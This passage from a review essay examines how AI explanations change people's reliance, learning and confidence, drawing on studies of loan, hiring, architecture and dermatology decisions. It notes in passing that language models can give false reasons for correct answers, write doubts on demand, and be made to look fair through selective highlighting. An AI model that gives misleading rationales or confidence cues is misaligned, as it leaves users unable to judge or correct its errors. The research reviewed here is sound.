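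Each average comes from a few dozen experts at most, and the effect in districts with many Green voters was only borderline significant, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The estimates were also not measurably less accurate than the other groups' estimates. The experiment is stronger evidence that a lesson can spread to another market than that the lesson does harm there.

Explanations that contradict people's beliefs can also do harm, even if people don't accept them. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in which counsellors at a public employment service made worse decisions when the attribution included a feature about which they held a conflicting belief. Wan, Belo and colleagues argue that such a feature draws attention away from other relevant ones. Their earlier work with employment counsellors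 found that features matching what counsellors already considered important raised their confidence. If both results hold, attributions can make counsellors surer of what they already think and distract them when they disagree.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

The attributions in Bauer's studies approximately described how a real model worked, but a language model can give a false reason for a correct answer. People who read that reason may believe it, and checking only the decisions won't reveal the problem.

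Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested this with 160 people, 40 in each of four groups. Participants classified pictures of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each person classified six pictures alone, twelve with the type of help assigned to their group, and six more alone, then described the three styles in writing. GPT-4o gave the advice, and the researchers made sure it was always right. In one group, however, the explanations pointed to details that were visible in the picture but typical of a different style.

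| | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2 |
| Advice alone | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4 |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0 |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6 |

Because the advice was always right, the first column also shows how often the three groups with AI followed it. People given wrong explanations still followed the advice 86% of the time. This was significantly less often than people given correct explanations, perhaps because some noticed that the reasons didn't fit.

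People who had seen wrong explanations wrote significantly worse descriptions of the styles than people who had seen the advice alone (p = 0.046). A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. The difference between people who had seen wrong explanations and those who had seen correct ones was smaller and not significant. Correct explanations did not lead to better descriptions than advice alone, so there is little evidence here that they helped people understand the styles.

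The paper also concludes that wrong explanations impaired people's later ability to do the task, but the evidence for this is weak. People who had read wrong explanations were not significantly less accurate on the last six pictures than either of the other groups with AI. Their accuracy had risen by about 11 points since the start, compared with about 14 in those groups. During the main task, participants could also open a correct description of the styles at any time, which may have limited the harm.

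So the wrong explanations mainly affected how people explained the styles, and did little harm to their ability to sort the pictures. This could still be serious for a loan officer. An officer who has learned the wrong reasons will pass them on to declined applicants who ask. The officer also needs the right reasons to recognise exceptions.

### Information that only the person has

An explanation can cover only what the AI knows, so people who focus on what it mentions may pay less attention to what they alone know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* tested this in a preregistered experiment in which 752 people played hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience. In the second half of the experiment, participants also saw a score for personality fit, as if they had met the candidate in person. The AI never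 had this score, and the researchers told participants so. The formula that determined who should be hired gave personality fit the most weight (1.5, against 1.2 for experience and 1 for education).

Participants made 20 decisions in each half, and earned money for accuracy both before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking", another saw a short reasoning trace, and a third saw a longer trace with three lines of reasoning that reached the same recommendation. The researchers adapted both traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning.

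| | No reasoning | Short trace | Long trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

The paper calls this agreement "trust", although it is a measure of reliance. Everyone agreed with the AI less once they had information it lacked, but those who saw its reasoning reduced their agreement by less, and their accuracy improved less. The length of the reasoning trace made no measurable difference to how often people agreed with the AI. Anchoring on the AI's answer is unlikely to explain the effect of seeing the reasoning, because participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's recommendation.

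"Crowds out" is a strong phrase for this result, since people who saw the long trace still got more than four-fifths of the benefit of the extra score. Part of the difference may also come from the first half of the experiment. According to the paper, the traces slightly improved accuracy there because people followed an AI that was better than they were, which would have left them less room to improve. Even so, the four-point rise in agreement in the second half is hard to justify, because the trace contained no information about the most important score.

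People could do worse or better in real settings than in the experiment. Participants received the private information as a number, were told that the AI didn't have it and were trained to use it. A loan officer has to notice without being told that the model has no data on the nurse's permanent contract. But the officer understands why the contract matters, while the participants had to work out the value of a fit score from only ten past decisions.

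### Do people learn from AI explanations?

People have picked up beliefs as a side effect of seeing AI explanations, and those beliefs have often been wrong. But explanations could also make people better at the task, which would help them recognise the AI's later errors.

Whether people learn from AI explanations seems to depend on how much work is left for them to do. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) showed people pairs of meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions, of which one tested what the person already knew, one came with some form of help and one tested what the person had learned.

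The learning score is the improvement from the first question to the third, divided by the largest possible improvement. If someone goes from 50% to 67% correct, the score is 0.17/0.50 = 0.34. Each experiment compared a form of AI help with two kinds of feedback given after the person answered: "right or wrong" alone, and "right or wrong" with an explanation.

| Form of AI help | Learning from the AI | Learning from "right or wrong" | Learning from feedback with explanation |
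|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three forms of AI help improved people's answers at the time. But people learned no more from a recommendation with an explanation than from being told "right" or "wrong", even though the explanation contained the fact they needed. Answering before seeing the recommendation made no difference, which surprised the researchers. When the AI gave only the fact and left people to work out the answer, they learned as much as from feedback with an explanation. Repeating this last experiment with new participants produced the same result.

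The likely reason is that people given a recommendation can answer without reading the explanation. But Gajos and Mamykina never compared an explanation alone with an explanation plus a recommendation in the same experiment. The display also differed, with green arrows pointing to the explanation in one design and to the recommended answer in the others. The AI was also always right. If it had made mistakes, people who learned more from its explanations might also have learned more falsehoods. The good results for explained feedback fit Berger and colleagues' argument that people learn from explanations when they also find out whether they were right.

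Another approach keeps the recommendation but explains why the AI chose it over an alternative. This is a *contrastive explanation*, and it answers the kind of question that Miller's review found people ask: "why this rather than that?" A doctor who expected one treatment and sees the AI recommend another wants to know what is wrong with the first, which may not be clear from a list of the second's merits.

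*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system that predicts which alternative the person has in mind. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, an inactive 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

The system scores each exercise by how well it matches the person's fitness, goals and preferences, using two sets of weights. One comes from an expert's choices and the other from the choices of ordinary people. The expert weights pick the recommendation, which for Natalie is pilates. The ordinary weights pick the most likely wrong answer, resistance training. The system then compares the two exercises on each factor:

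difference = expert weight × (match of pilates − match of resistance training)

The explanation leaves out factors on which the exercises are equal. GPT-4 turns the rest into a short text, in this case explaining that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does much more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation would list everything in favour of pilates, including that Natalie can do it indoors and in a group.

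The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with one version of the system or with no AI, then five more alone. Their scores on the last five, adjusted for their scores on the first five, measured how much they had learned.

| | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% |
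| Contrast with the predicted wrong answer | 47% |

People learned significantly more from explanations that drew a contrast with the answer they were predicted to give than from ordinary explanations. Immediately after practice, they scored eight percentage points higher, or 0.4 more correct answers out of five. Nobody has shown that the difference lasts. Some of the benefit may also have come from seeing any second option rather than from predicting the person's mistake, since the advantage over a random alternative was only marginally significant.

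The comparison with the group without AI is less reliable. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% while using the AI but, as they describe it, did not apply this rule to the group without AI. This could have made the groups with AI look better, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

The contrastive explanations did not help people catch errors during the task. People followed 58% of the AI's wrong recommendations whether they saw the ordinary explanation or the contrast with the predicted answer. The test was hard because the AI's errors were the wrong answers people were most likely to choose anyway. Even so, on the questions the AI got wrong, people with AI were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

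The benefits also varied between people. With the predicted contrast, those who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low. Gajos and Mamykina found a similar gap between people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't. How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

### Recognising an unfair model

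People sometimes want an explanation to find out whether a model discriminates. If the loan model lowers women's scores, an attribution that lists "sex" shows this. But a model can also discriminate through facts that look relevant. It might not use sex as an input and instead give great weight to career breaks, which women take more often. The attribution would then list "career break", which sounds like a legitimate concern for a lender.

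*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) studied how people react to explanations that highlight words in a text. An AI judged from short biographies whether each person was a teacher or a professor, and participants could override it. Some participants saw words related to the job highlighted, while others saw words related to gender highlighted.

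ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* reports that people who saw job-related words highlighted often assumed the AI was free of gender bias and were less likely to override it. People who saw gendered words highlighted overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often. But these overrides were no more accurate, and neither kind of highlighting made people more accurate than having no explanation.

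People judged the model's fairness by the kind of words it highlighted, which did not help them find the biographies it had got wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that explanations that appear relevant to the task lead people to accept errors that fit a stereotype, such as labeling a female professor a teacher. A developer could make a biased model look fair just by choosing which words to highlight.

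Explanations that address fairness directly may work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment on parole decisions with explanations designed to expose racial bias in the AI's recommendations. The explanations reduced bias in people's decisions but did not significantly reduce automation bias. Racial bias also seemed harder to suppress than bias between the sexes. The two studies are compatible, because people in the parole experiment did not have to infer unfairness from a list of features. However, an explanation can describe a model's bias only after someone has measured it.

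In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants who were not professional lenders to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants became more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it was more profitable. A study that scored only repayment might count some of these overrides as underreliance on the AI, because measures of accuracy leave out the participants' moral reason for them.

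But when their own bonus depended on repayment, participants sought out the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which summarises an earlier version of the paper, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores and only about 45% chose to see explanations. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, people paid for repayment were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people whose pay did not depend on repayment. This gap almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information, so people seem to have skipped explanations to avoid learning that the profitable choice was discriminatory, not simply to save time.

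Chan found that people also undervalue explanations when fairness is not at stake. In a second experiment, an AI labelled a borrower high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants could now discount the label if the gap was the reason for it. But the amount they would pay fell by about 26%. It rose, by about 24%, only when the researchers guided them through the logic.

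Chan's result suggests that many loan officers who knew about the nurse's permanent contract would also see less need for the attribution, even though that knowledge is what makes the attribution useful to them.

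## How explanations change confidence

A loan officer can feel sure that the final decision is right, that the AI is right about this applicant, or that they understand how the model works. An explanation can change any of these three judgments, and each can be wrong while the other two are accurate. In the invented example below, the first figure in each cell is what the officer believes and the second is the true value.

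| | My final decisions are right | The AI is right in these cases | I can predict the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | **95% / 80%** | 80% / 80% | 70% / 70% |
| David | 90% / 90% | **95% / 70%** | 70% / 70% |
| Elena | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | **90% / 55%** |

Clara knows how often the model is wrong but mistakenly thinks she corrects most of its errors, so she asks for a second opinion too rarely. David trusts the model too much on people who have recently changed jobs, but he phones every employer before deciding, so his decisions are as good as he thinks, at least while he has time to phone. Elena has seen the bank's records and knows how often she and the model are each right. But she thinks she could predict the model's answer for nine out of ten new applicants, when she would do little better than a coin toss. If the bank asked her which applicants the model handles badly,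 she would give a confident but unreliable answer.

### Confidence from advice alone

AI advice can make people much more confident even without an explanation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, much as a loan officer can ask for more documents or refer an application.

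In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions. Those who could ask the AI declined only 3%. Another experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. These are the results for participants who had no money at stake:

| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 |

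People's average confidence almost matched their accuracy without AI, but exceeded it by about 66 points with AI. Some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. They asked for advice less often and got 17% of answers right with AI, but their average confidence was still 73.5. In a later experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and people again almost stopped saying "I don't know".

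The researchers picked questions that a fairly weak model would get wrong, so these figures don't show how often AI misleads people in everyday use. Stronger models they checked often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so trusting a chatbot about a film is usually more reasonable than it was here. The experiments also didn't compare advice with and without an explanation, so they only give a baseline for how much advice itself can raise confidence.

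### Confidence in the final answer

Cohen and colleagues measured how the confidence of 27 people solving visual puzzles changed at each step of a staged reveal. The explanation was a heatmap in one block of puzzles and a language model's rationale in the other.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
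| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy. It also did not help them recover from the AI's errors, since on puzzles that the AI got wrong, people were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. On puzzles that the AI got right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

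This confidence may have been justified, even though it looks false. From the first stage to the last, accuracy rose by about 12 points and confidence rose slightly. People may have trusted the AI's answer too little at first, and the explanation may have persuaded them to trust it more. A five-point rating can't establish whether this happened, and the extra time to think may also have contributed.

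The AI's answer had no effect on confidence in the puzzle study, but it had a large effect in the film experiments. Most people in the film experiments probably had little idea what colour the turtle was, so any answer filled a gap in their knowledge. In the puzzle study, people had already committed to an answer. Each block continued until they had disagreed with the AI four times or finished eight puzzles, so the AI often contradicted them, which gave them a reason for doubt as well as a better answer.

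### How reliable the AI seems

People who can't check an answer have to judge it partly by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied this with 301 participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each participant read 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

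A language model assigns probabilities to the words it might write next. Users normally see only the text, but the researchers used these probabilities to calculate the model's confidence in each answer. They then compared how well the model's confidence and the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers measured how well confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones using the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if someone rates two right answers at 90% and 60% and two wrong ones at 70% and 50%, the right answer has the higher rating in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The models' own confidence had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. The ratings of people who read the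 models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of only about 0.6, so the explanations left out most of the information about which answers were doubtful.

People also overestimated how often the models answered the multiple-choice questions correctly. The size of this error is hard to apply to everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions in the study.

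In a second experiment, the models wrote long and short explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". A third version gave only the opening phrase and the answer, which makes it close to a prediction-only condition. The phrases strongly affected people's confidence in the AI's answer, and so did length. People were more confident with a short explanation than with none, and more confident still with a long one. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Both scores are low partly because the experiment assigned the phrases regardless of the model's confidence.

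The models could also produce doubts when prompted to. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the right answer was that they then have the same velocity. When prompted to sound unsure, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader could not have known that the doubt came from the prompt.

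Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two already matched, such as those where people had read "I am not sure" and the model's confidence was low. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

This is good evidence that honest wording could help, but no participant used a system that always worded its answers this way. People who used one regularly might learn to rely on the opening phrase and skip the reasons. The benefit also depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With an AUC of about 0.75, if you paired a right answer with a wrong one, the wrong one would still have the higher confidence roughly a quarter of the time. The participants also knew little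 about the multiple-choice subjects, so they had to rely on the wording more than an experienced loan officer would.

The models in this study are now old, but Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that current AI tools still present wrong answers in polished, confident language. Similarly, a rationale for declining the nurse's loan at the bank could sound as certain as one for an applicant with a 60% risk, even though the nurse's estimated risk of 24% is just above the 20% cut-off.

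### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. They also answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain how the things worked. Participants overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

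The illusion probably has several causes. People can mistake knowing the names of a device's parts for knowing how the parts work together. They also rarely practise explaining complicated things, and it is harder to tell whether an explanation is complete than whether a simple answer, such as the name of a capital city, is right. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people also confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works.

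A feature attribution could encourage all of this, since it lists the parts of a decision with a number for each. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested this with an imaginary lending website. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Facts that had raised the estimate were in red cells, and those that had lowered it were in blue. Participants could load more requests or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction.

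In the study, 40 people took part under a moderator's supervision and 107 took part online. At each stage, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they knew roughly which facts mattered most, and a 7 meant they also knew how the facts affected one another.

| Average self-rated understanding | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | – | 4.33 |
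| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of their understanding | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions, most of which asked people to predict the model's estimate for a new borrower. The supervised group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Participants had therefore learned something about the model, but much less than many of them had thought. After seeing their results, the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

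People struggled partly because the effect of one fact could depend on others. For example, a short time in a job might add six points to one applicant's risk and almost nothing to another's. An attribution shows how much a fact contributed to one applicant's estimate, but not when that contribution would be different. One participant decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk and missed that other facts, such as the borrower's gender, also affected the estimate.

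The study is better evidence that people overestimate their understanding than that explanations cause them to do so. The online participants always saw the predictions first, so some of the rise from 4.33 to 4.75 may have come from spending more time with the model. Everyone who took the test had already seen explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations taught them. It is also natural for people to lower their ratings after a poor test result.

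Trying to explain the model lowered the supervised group's ratings but had no clear effect on the online group's. The supervised participants wrote for about 11 minutes, compared with seven for the online group, and had explored the explanations for more than twice as long. People may notice gaps in their understanding only when they make a serious effort to explain the model, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

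Chromik and colleagues did not test whether the illusion leads to worse decisions. The fashion company study by DeStefano and colleagues suggests it can, since employees who overestimated how well they understood a model seem to have rejected recommendations they should have followed.

Chatbots may create a similar illusion about the subjects they explain. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025) reports that interacting with ChatGPT magnifies the illusion of explanatory depth. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that belief in a source's authority can also lead people to mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

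### When explanations improve calibration

People who are sure of themselves are less likely to take advice. In the staged reveal, each extra point of initial confidence reduced the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This protects people from bad advice if their confidence is justified, but otherwise it can lead them to reject good advice.

An explanation might help by showing people that they know less than they thought. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, give the example of a loan officer who learns that a model puts great weight on whether an applicant is a new client. She had never thought this mattered, and begins to wonder whether she judges new clients as well as she had assumed.

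Their first experiment tested this with 149 German estate agents. Each agent estimated the prices of flats and decided which ones to leave to an AI, without seeing the AI's estimates. Before starting, half saw charts of how each feature, such as floor area, generally affected the AI's prices. These *global explanations* describe a model's behaviour as a whole, whereas most explanations in earlier experiments concerned one case at a time.

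Agents without the charts expected 54.2% of their estimates to be within 10% of the listed price, but only 10.8% were. Agents who saw the charts expected 43.7% and achieved 14.4%, so their overconfidence was 29.3 points instead of 43.3. Most of the improvement came from lower confidence, and the small difference in accuracy could be chance. Agents who saw the charts also left more flats to the AI (54% against 41%), and their average error across all flats was about €184,000, compared with €335,000 for those without the charts.

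The AI alone would have had an average error of about €114,000, and the agents would have done better by leaving every flat to it. Almost anything that made them doubt themselves would therefore have helped. The agents never saw the AI's estimates before choosing, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed its mistakes.

The second experiment is more informative because it measured confidence in individual cases. In it, 200 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans. An earlier test without AI had shown which loans people tended to judge correctly. Global explanations reduced average overconfidence from 11.8 points to 4.2.

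| | Easier loans | Harder loans |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the earlier test | 80.5% | 46.2% |
| Confidence without explanations | 69.8% | 67.5% |
| Confidence with explanations | 66.2% | 61.0% |

Confidence fell more on the harder loans, as it should have. But even with explanations, people were only about five points more confident on the easier loans, although their accuracy was 34 points higher. They were already underconfident on the easier loans, and the explanations made this worse. Most of the improvement therefore came from a general loss of confidence, which helps only people who were too confident before. If Clara's confidence fell from 95% to 85%, it would be much closer to her true accuracy of 80%. With the same fall, an equally accurate officer who started at 75% would drop to 65% and be less well calibrated.

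Confidence fell mainly among people who felt that the AI's approach differed from their own, and hardly changed among those who found it similar. This comparison is less reliable than the main result because people rated the similarity themselves after seeing the explanations. The finding also differs somewhat from that of Wan and colleagues' study of employment counsellors, in which familiar-looking explanations made people more confident. Agreement with the model did not make people doubt themselves in either study, so an explanation is unlikely to warn someone who shares the model's mistakes.

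The wording experiment suggests that "I am not sure" can help people judge a particular answer, instead of just lowering their confidence in all answers, if the phrase appears mainly when the model is likely to be wrong. Explanations of individual cases can also improve calibration in some settings, as narrative explanations did for physicians in an experiment described in the next section.

A surprising explanation can also mislead people who were right to be confident. Von Zahn and colleagues warn that some experts may come to undervalue their own ability and hand over to the AI cases they could have judged well. For example, an officer may rightly ignore recent job changes when assessing nurses. After learning that the model treats job changes as a serious risk, the officer might start to doubt that judgment and let the model decide.

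## How expertise and the order of advice change the effect

What people already know should affect how they respond to AI explanations. A loan officer who knows how nurses change jobs, for example, can dismiss a reason that would convince a newcomer. When the explanation appears should also matter, because someone who has already decided can compare it with their own answer. Much of the evidence on both points comes from medicine, where researchers have shown AI advice to laypeople, students and physicians. Laypeople are worth studying in their own right, since one in three people in a poll by the health research organisation KFF, cited by the trade publication DHInsights, said they used AI chatbots for health advice.

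### Moles and melanomas

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports two experiments. In the first, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed an ordinary mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 photographs, once with an AI's help and once without. The AI was right about ten of the 12.

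One group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, which is close to a prediction-only condition. The other groups also saw an explanation, which was either a heatmap, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a narrative written by GPT-4V. To get the narratives, the researchers gave GPT-4V the first model's diagnosis and asked it to explain the diagnosis, listing only features it was certain of.

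| Change in laypeople's accuracy, in points | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With narrative | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures come from the preprint. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published article, gives the same gain and loss for narratives, rounded to about 13% and 21%.

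Compared with the bare answer, narratives raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. By the break-even formula from the section on measurement, narratives therefore give higher accuracy than the bare answer if the AI is right in more than 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%, of cases. By the same calculation, the AI has to be right about 61% of the time before narratives beat no AI, and about 63% of the time before the bare answer does. So on these figures, whenever the AI is accurate enough to be worth showing to laypeople, narratives give higher accuracy than the bare answer.

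But the calculation counts every mistake equally, even though missing a melanoma is much worse than mistaking an ordinary mole for one. With AI, people's accuracy on ordinary moles rose by 11.1 points, which meant fewer false alarms, but their accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which was not significant.

The break-even point is also imprecise. Neither the 4.8-point gain nor the 6.5-point loss was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.18 and 0.11), and neither was the difference in overall accuracy. But narratives did significantly widen the gap between people's results on right and wrong advice, which combines the two effects (p = 0.03). Heatmaps and similar photographs did not measurably widen it. This is moderate evidence that narratives made laypeople follow the AI more, but much weaker evidence about the size of the gain or the loss.

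Laypeople also responded to narratives that specialists considered poor. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the dermatologists rated its explanation poorly, laypeople who saw narratives improved by roughly 9 points more than those who saw similar photographs and 11 points more than those who saw heatmaps.

The narratives rarely invented anything. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the narrative described the mole's two halves as mismatched. This was roughly true, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too, so a reader could check the description against the photograph and still accept the wrong diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, narratives also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. According to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*,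 Zewe's MIT report on the published article, people were more confident in their wrong answers when they had read a narrative.

### Physicians on a harder task

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right about 79% of the time. This task was much harder than telling moles from melanomas, so the two groups' results are not directly comparable. The physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without AI and about 33% with it.

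| Physicians' improvement, in points | First diagnosis right | One of three right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| With heatmap | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| With similar photographs | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| With narrative | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Narratives helped physicians least, whether accuracy was measured by their first diagnosis or by any of their three. Zewe reports that physicians did best with the prediction alone. That is true of their first diagnosis, but the 8-point gap between the prediction alone and the narratives was not significant. When any of the three diagnoses counted, physicians did best with heatmaps. The safest reading is that narratives did not improve the physicians' accuracy.

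Narratives may have improved calibration, the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 among physicians who read narratives and 0.08 without AI, a significant difference (p = 0.018). The advantage persisted when the AI was wrong, while the other kinds of support made calibration worse in those cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the narratives and so thought harder about them. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the p-value reported for the 0.49 correlation (0.010) fits a group of only about 26 people.

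The result that drew most attention was that wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with it. Columbia DBMI calls expertise a firewall. But physicians who were right only 11.5% of the time had very little accuracy to lose. Let *h* be the share of cases in which people would have been right alone, and *s* the share of those in which wrong advice makes them switch. Then:

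loss of accuracy = *h* × *s*

Laypeople were right about 70% of the time without AI and lost 21.1 points to wrong advice with a narrative, so *s* was around 30%. If the physicians had switched exactly as readily, they would have lost 0.115 × 30%, or about 3.5 points. Each physician saw only two or three wrong answers, so the experiment could easily have missed a loss of that size. (This assumes that the photographs the AI got wrong were about as hard for people as the others.)

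Moreover, a physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis keeps the same accuracy score, although the patient may now be treated for what the AI wrongly diagnosed. To find out whether the physicians resisted the AI's errors, we would need the overreliance rate, which is how often they entered the AI's wrong diagnosis. Accuracy alone is a poor substitute for that rate when a task has hundreds of possible answers.

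The physicians resisted a lot of good advice. Copying the AI's answer every time would have given the right diagnosis in about 79% of cases, but the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 33%. They therefore put at most about two in five of the AI's right answers first. Some of their apparent skill at spotting errors may have been a general reluctance to put the AI's answer first.

The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which removes the difference in difficulty. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of "deferential" participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). However, this label covers anyone who got no case right when the AI was wrong. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get two such cases wrong about 78% of the time, and would then count as deferential.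 Students who knew less dermatology would get the label more often even if they followed the AI no more than the physicians did. The same problem affects the finding that deferential laypeople had been less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5%).

### Clinicians with more to lose

Clinicians who are usually right without AI provide a better test of the effect of wrong advice, which does mislead them. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge the causes of patients' breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The researchers also included deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

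Predictions from the biased models cut the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Clinicians who also saw heatmaps lost 9.1 points, even though the heatmaps could have exposed the bias by highlighting parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis. The difference of about two points was not significant, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps may have helped a little, but they did not make a badly biased model obvious to trained readers, as people hope an explanation will. With an ordinary model, the clinicians gained 2.9 points from predictions alone and 4.4 with heatmaps.

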